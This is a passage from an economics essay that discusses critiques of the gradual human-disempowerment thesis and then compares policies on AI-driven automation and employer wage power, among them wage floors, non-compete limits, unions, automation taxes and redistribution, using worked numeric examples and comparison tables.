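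Critics disagree most about the failure to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that could slow it down. People might organise against AI, elect governments that restrict it, or refuse to use it. They would respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so a warning about losing power could help prevent that loss. Fear of a collapse also changes what customers do in a bank run, although in that case their reaction causes the collapse.

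Jedlička is right that resistance could change the outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be stronger if it covered resistance more fully. But they do argue that people might fail to coordinate, because firms that profit from AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, and because companies and countries that held back would lose out to those that did not. Jedlička's historical examples show that societies can redirect technology, but they come from times when governments and employers still needed people, so they do not show that people could do the same after losing most of their economic importance. His objection is much stronger if people resist early, while their labour still matters.

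*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a separate reply, that governments could redistribute the income from AI, while other kinds of lost power would need political safeguards. This answers the concern about poverty better than the one about influence, because people who had already lost their influence might not be able to get a government to start redistributing income or to keep doing so. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people become richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces.

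So-so automation could weaken strikes, but it would probably not end a government's dependence on workers. If the government taxed wages and profits at the same rate, workers would still supply 55% of the revenue in the earlier example of so-so automation. For wages to fall to 10% of output while the hourly wage stayed at $36, output per hour would have to rise sixfold, to $360, which only extremely productive AI could achieve. Workers would be no poorer than before, but the government would get 90% of its tax revenue from the owners.

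## Policies for the transition, judged by the mechanism they address

Some policies stop a firm from buying machines but leave its workers as badly paid as before. Others raise pay, which can save jobs or eliminate them. The outcome depends on why the firm automates, as the earlier example of a local market shows. Without any policy, the market's only employer hires 12 workers at $12 an hour and buys four machines at $24. The table gives surplus in dollars an hour.

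| Policy | Workers | Machines | Wage | Worker surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | $12 | 72 | 344 |
| Wage floor of $20 | 20 | 0 | $20 | 200 | 400 |
| Wage floor of $26 | 0 | 16 | – | 0 | 128 |
| Tax of $3 per machine | 13.33 | 0 | $13.33 | 88.89 | 355.56 |
| A second employer of equal size | 16 | 0 | $16 | 128 | 384 |

Like the minimum wages discussed earlier, a wage floor stops the employer from automating if it is below the price of a machine, but leads the employer to replace every worker if it is above that price.

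The tax raises the cost of a machine to $27. Hiring one more worker costs at most $26.67, so the employer stops automating. But it can still hold down pay by hiring few people, and its 13.33 workers earn only $13.33 each. The tax also brings in no money, because the employer no longer buys machines.

A second employer reduces the cost of hiring. When each firm has half the workers, each gives half as many raises when the wage goes up. The sixteenth worker then adds $24 to her employer's costs, the same as a machine.

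The wage floor of $20 gives the best result, but it becomes dangerous as machines get cheaper. If their price fell to $18, the employer would respond to the same floor by replacing all 20 workers with 22 machines, while a competitive market would still employ 18 people. Real job losses would be more gradual, because machines do some tasks much better than others.

### Wage floors

Azar and colleagues conclude from their model that minimum wages could reduce automation where employers have power over wages, but they did not test this. The studies of minimum wages and robots described earlier mostly found more automation, but they did not separate employers with this power from others.

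The evidence on jobs is much better. Caldwell and colleagues report a median estimate of about −0.13 for the own-wage elasticity of employment. This means that if a minimum wage raises the affected workers' pay by 10%, employment in that group falls by about 1.3%, so the group as a whole earns nearly 9% more. Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues find that minimum wages have a more favourable effect on employment in more concentrated labour markets, and two other studies support this.

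Small job losses after a minimum wage increase don't prove that employers have market power. After a large increase in Hungary's minimum wage, researchers found modest losses that a competitive model could explain. Customers kept buying when prices rose, and firms could not easily replace workers with other inputs. If AI makes workers easier to replace, past minimum wage increases may be a poor guide to future job losses.

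A government could also pay firms to hire. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that combining a minimum wage with payroll subsidies could limit the damage from a regulator's mistakes. In the local market, a subsidy of $8 an hour per worker would lead the employer to hire 16 people at $16 and buy no machines. The subsidy avoids the risk of setting the minimum wage too high, but it would cost the government $128 an hour and raise the employer's profit.

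The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, though many states require more. Even a much higher minimum would not affect most of the office jobs exposed to AI, because they pay well above it. Wage floors that unions negotiate for a whole industry, as in Germany, can cover better-paid jobs.

### Competition for workers

If the two employers in the table merged, the market would return to 12 workers and four machines. Blocking the merger would protect both pay and jobs. Competition authorities have begun to consider workers when they review mergers. Evidence from large hospital mergers supports this, since wage growth slowed after them, and slowed more where unions were weak.

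Caldwell and colleagues nevertheless doubt that merger review will be the main remedy for employer power, because much of that power exists even where there are many employers. An authority that looks only for pay cuts could also miss some of the harm, because a merger may instead lead to layoffs where firms pay extra to motivate staff.

Authorities can also act against contracts that make it harder to change jobs. Some fast-food and other chains have barred their branches from hiring one another's staff, and some temp agencies and gig platforms forbid clients to hire workers directly. Non-compete agreements are common even in fast food, where workers know few trade secrets. They are also common in places where courts won't enforce them, so changing the law may achieve little unless workers know about it.

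The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in April 2024. A Texas court blocked the rule that August, finding that the FTC lacked the authority to issue it. According to Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*, the commission voted 3–1 on September 5, 2025 to drop its appeal. State law now decides whether an employer can enforce a non-compete, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule* explains.

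State laws on non-competes range from bans in California and Minnesota to a Florida law that favours employers, according to Terms.Law's *The FTC’s Noncompete Ban Is Dead* (2025). Hogan Lovells reported in the spring of 2026 that more states had begun to outlaw many or most of these agreements.

The FTC still brings individual cases. The day before the vote, it filed a complaint against Gateway Services, the largest pet cremation company in the United States (Steptoe, *FTC Abandons National Noncompete Rule but Employer Compliance Risks Remain*). In *Rule Abandoned, Crackdown Continues*, Squire Patton Boggs expects future cases to focus on low- and middle-wage workers and on firms that impose non-competes on all their workers.

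Immigration rules can also tie workers to one employer. The reform in the United Arab Emirates greatly raised η, but evidence on the American H-1B visa for skilled workers is mixed. One study found that gaining permanent residence did not change these workers' pay, and another found that it raised pay by 5.5%.

More competition for workers would probably raise pay much more noticeably than it would slow automation. Suppose new rules raised η from 2 to 3. Under the wage rule, pay would rise from 67% to 75% of marginal revenue product. By the earlier formula, the incentive to automate would fall about as much as it would if machines became 6% more expensive. AI prices have recently fallen by far more than that, which could quickly outweigh this effect.

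Freer movement between jobs could also discourage useful investment, as the earlier evidence on non-competes and machine learning suggests.

### Collective bargaining

A union can counter an employer's power directly. Caldwell and colleagues cite research in which workers at unionised firms received a larger share of their marginal revenue product. In Norway, union members earn a larger pay premium where employers are more concentrated. But employers with power over wages have more to lose from a union, so they are willing to spend a lot to keep one out.

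Bargaining can also discourage investment through hold-up, in which a firm fears that workers will demand a share of the gains after it has paid for a machine. In the earlier example, this fear cost the firm and its workers a joint gain of $50 a day. If the union agreed in advance to take $20 of that gain, the firm would buy the machine and both sides would benefit. Unions can therefore reduce hold-up by negotiating before a firm buys new technology.

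Most of the data on union contracts and AI concern software that manages and monitors workers. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on such software. The most common provision required employers to tell workers before introducing the software, and the least common was a right to see the data it collects. Nearly half of the members didn't know enough about their contract to answer, so the true share could be higher.

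Members whose contracts had more of these provisions also felt better informed. According to an appendix from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the survey, each additional provision was associated with a 0.21-point increase, on a five-point scale, in members' agreement that they had a meaningful say over technology, after controlling for union, industry and personal characteristics. However, members who follow union affairs may simply know more about both their contract and the technology.

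Few American workers have a union to negotiate for them. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) reports that the number of workers with union representation in 2025 was the highest since 2009, but total employment had also grown, and the share of workers with representation was the highest only since 2023. The provisions are also least common in retail and education, and Hertel-Fernandez finds that the industries with the most provisions are not those where workers report the most monitoring.

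### The case for bargaining power as AI policy

The EPI argues that the best AI policy is to give workers more bargaining power, however the technology develops. The main statement of this view, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer 2024), recommends better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions, and low unemployment.

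In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, while unemployment was low and most workers got real raises. After 2000, the share of people with only a high school education who had jobs fell sharply in the United States but not in the other rich countries compared, which had access to similar technology. This suggests that policy mattered more than technology.

Bivens and Zipperer also warn that rules about a particular technology can miss the underlying problem. In the mid-2010s, some employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. Banning the software would have helped some of those people get jobs, but other applicants would have missed out instead, because there were too few jobs.

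This is a good argument for policies that would help workers even if AI turned out to matter little. The argument is weaker if AI can do most of their work more cheaply. Firms in the late 1990s still needed people for most tasks, so we can't infer from that period how well bargaining power would hold up if they didn't. In the local market, workers who were strong enough to demand $26 would lose their jobs to $24 machines. The threat of automation can also weaken unions, as the evidence from East Germany suggests.

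Bargaining also does little for people whom firms never hire, such as freelancers and young applicants, because union contracts usually don't cover them. A union that protects current staff could even lead a firm to cut hiring further. Low unemployment and social insurance would help these people more.

Bivens and Zipperer accept that they could be wrong about AI. In a May 2026 discussion, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still described its level of alarm as fairly low, but said society would have to redistribute ownership if AI greatly reduced the value of work. The institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also supports banning the most harmful uses of AI in the workplace.

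### Rules on AI layoffs and algorithmic pay

American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whether or not AI caused it. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies also report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large layoffs.

Advance notice of layoffs gives people time to look for work, and reporting could improve on the current layoff counts, which rely on the reasons firms announce. Neither changes how much a firm saves by automating, but severance pay reduces those savings by making each layoff more expensive. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, severance pay reduces excessive automation but doesn't eliminate it.

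Other proposals concern software that manages people. In *Who's Got the Power* (July 2026), the American privacy group EPIC urged Congress to pass two bills. The No Robot Bosses Act would limit employers' reliance on automated decisions, and the Stop Spying Bosses Act would restrict surveillance. EPIC also supports the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a state bill that would have required human involvement when software disciplined or fired workers.

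States may act before Congress does. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* lists state limits on surveillance, data collection and automated decisions among the options. EPI's main concern is that the federal government could override such laws.

The EU has gone further, especially for people who find work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive requires companies that run these apps to tell workers about automated systems that affect their pay, and to have a human decide whether to close a worker's account. Member countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The EU's AI Act also treats software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring staff as high-risk, and will require human oversight of it once those provisions take effect.

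Limits on personalised pay could lead employers to automate and cut jobs. In the version of the local market where the employer knew the lowest wage each worker would accept, it hired 20 people, left them with no surplus and bought no machines. If a law made it pay everyone the same wage, it would hire 12 people at $12 an hour and buy four machines. Workers' combined surplus would rise to $72 an hour, but eight people would lose their jobs. Adding a wage floor of $20 an hour would keep all 20 jobs and raise the combined surplus to $200 an hour.

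### Taxes on automation and AI

A tax on automation makes most sense when a firm's machines impose costs on others. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, these costs are the sales that rivals lose when displaced workers spend less. The right tax equals the part of the lost spending that the firm ignores:

tax per automated task = d × (1 − 1/N)

In the earlier example with ten firms, d was $4, so the tax would be $3.60. It would reduce the share of tasks that firms automate from 76% to 40%, the rate that maximises their combined profit. If displaced workers recovered 90% of their pay instead of 60%, the tax would be 90 cents. If they found better-paid jobs, the government should subsidise automation instead. The right tax therefore depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover, which nobody can yet measure well for AI.

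The tax could also help displaced workers indirectly if the government spent the revenue on retraining that led to better jobs. This would lower d and therefore the tax needed.

Balmaceda also finds that a tax on automated jobs can prevent wasteful automation. In the earlier example of his model, a firm with an η of 4 could make $2 an hour more with a machine than with a worker, so a tax slightly above $2 an hour would lead the firm to keep the worker but would not raise her pay.

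However, tax authorities may find it hard to tell which machines replace workers. Balmaceda's alternative is a tax on technology in general, which would also make tools that help workers more expensive. Suppose AI accounts for $3 of the $30 an hour the worker adds, and the tax leads the firm to stop paying for the AI. With an η of 4, her pay would fall from $24 to $21.60. The tax could also increase automation if it reduced the profit on workers by more than the profit on machines.

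To slow the use of AI, the EPI suggests a "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI models process. This tax would have the same drawback, since most firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks. It would fall most heavily on AI agents, but agents can also help workers.

The best evidence on robot taxes comes from South Korea, which reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. Research that Balmaceda cites found that firms then invested less in automation and employed more people. Wage inequality fell because pay in the upper half of the scale grew more slowly. The government also gained more revenue than the smaller credit alone would explain. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017, although Balmaceda says it proposed one.

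### Subsidies for adopting AI

Firooz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about AI. In their model, the best policy is a subsidy of about 3% of revenue for firms that use it, which would benefit people as much as a 0.35% rise in consumption. If firms can improve AI with their own data, the best subsidy rises to 4%.

The answer differs because the model includes firms' power over their prices but not employers' power over wages. Firms with power over their prices produce too little, and a subsidy leads them to produce more.

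In the local market, a 3% subsidy on revenue would lead the employer to buy about 0.7 more machines and hire no more workers, because another worker would add more than $24 to its costs. Customers might gain from lower prices, but workers would still earn $12. A government worried about employer power would therefore need another policy to raise pay.

### Taxing and sharing the gains

Governments can also allow automation and redistribute the income afterwards. A tax on the single employer's profit would not change its choice of 12 workers and four machines, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after tax. A tax of about 6% would raise enough to repay workers what they lost when the employer bought the machines. Raising their surplus to the level of a competitive market would require a tax of 47%.

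Jackson and Kanik study whom to tax as AI improves. In the earlier example with competing AI suppliers, a replaceable worker's pay fell from $20 to $10 an hour while an engineer's rose from $20 to $40. Taxing the engineer's pay at 25% and giving the revenue to the worker would restore the worker's $20 and still leave the engineer with $30. The necessary rate depends on the aim of the policy and on how productive AI has become.

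| AI's productivity, as a multiple of what firms needed to start using it | Tax on the engineer that restores the worker's old pay | Tax that gives both the same income |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 19% | 47% |

Restoring the worker's old pay becomes easier after a certain point, because the engineer's income keeps growing while the worker can lose at most $20. But giving them equal incomes requires ever higher taxes. These calculations assume that taxes don't affect how much people work. If engineers worked less or moved abroad, the government would collect less.

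If one company supplies all the AI, the government can tax its profit too. In the example with a monopoly supplier, the worker lost $6.10 an hour but the supplier earned only $4.70, so even taking the whole profit would not cover the worker's loss. The engineer would have to pay the other $1.40.

Some AI companies have supported such taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote an OpenAI proposal to raise taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that policy will involve taxing people like him and perhaps AI companies specifically.

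Shared ownership would give workers part of the profits directly, but it may do little to slow automation. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, giving workers half of all profits would reduce automation only from 76% to 75% of tasks in the ten-firm example. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, since each would recover only about 5 cents in sales for every dollar it gave away. A basic income for everyone would leave automation unchanged in the model, though it would protect people's living standards.

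### How the policies compare

Most of these policies would help workers even if employer power did not speed up automation. The main exception is a tax on automation, which would then need another justification.

| Policy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Main risk | Does it still help if employer power does not speed up automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage floor | Employers hold down pay and hiring | Small job losses on average; effect on automation by powerful employers untested | Firms replace workers if the floor exceeds the cost of a machine | Yes, by raising pay |
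| Merger review | Too few employers | Wage growth slowed after large hospital mergers | It misses most sources of employer power | Yes |
| Limits on non-competes and no-poach agreements | Contracts keep workers from leaving | Workplaces adopted less machine learning when workers could leave more easily | Firms train staff less | Yes |
| Collective bargaining | Workers have little say over pay and technology | Workers in unionised firms receive more of what they add | Firms invest less, and people they never hire gain nothing | Yes |
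| Limits on monitoring and personalised pay | Software gives employers more control over pay and effort | Mostly theory | Uniform pay could increase automation | Yes |
| Tax on automation | Firms ignore costs that their machines impose on others | Korean firms automated less and employed more people | It also discourages useful technology and leaves pay low | Only if firms automate too much for other reasons |
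| Subsidy for AI adoption | Firms with power over prices produce too little | One model | Firms may add machines but no jobs | Yes, for customers, and the case for it is stronger |
| Taxes on gains, or shared ownership | A few people receive most of the gains | Models only | Tax revenue may fall short, and firms automate as before | Yes |
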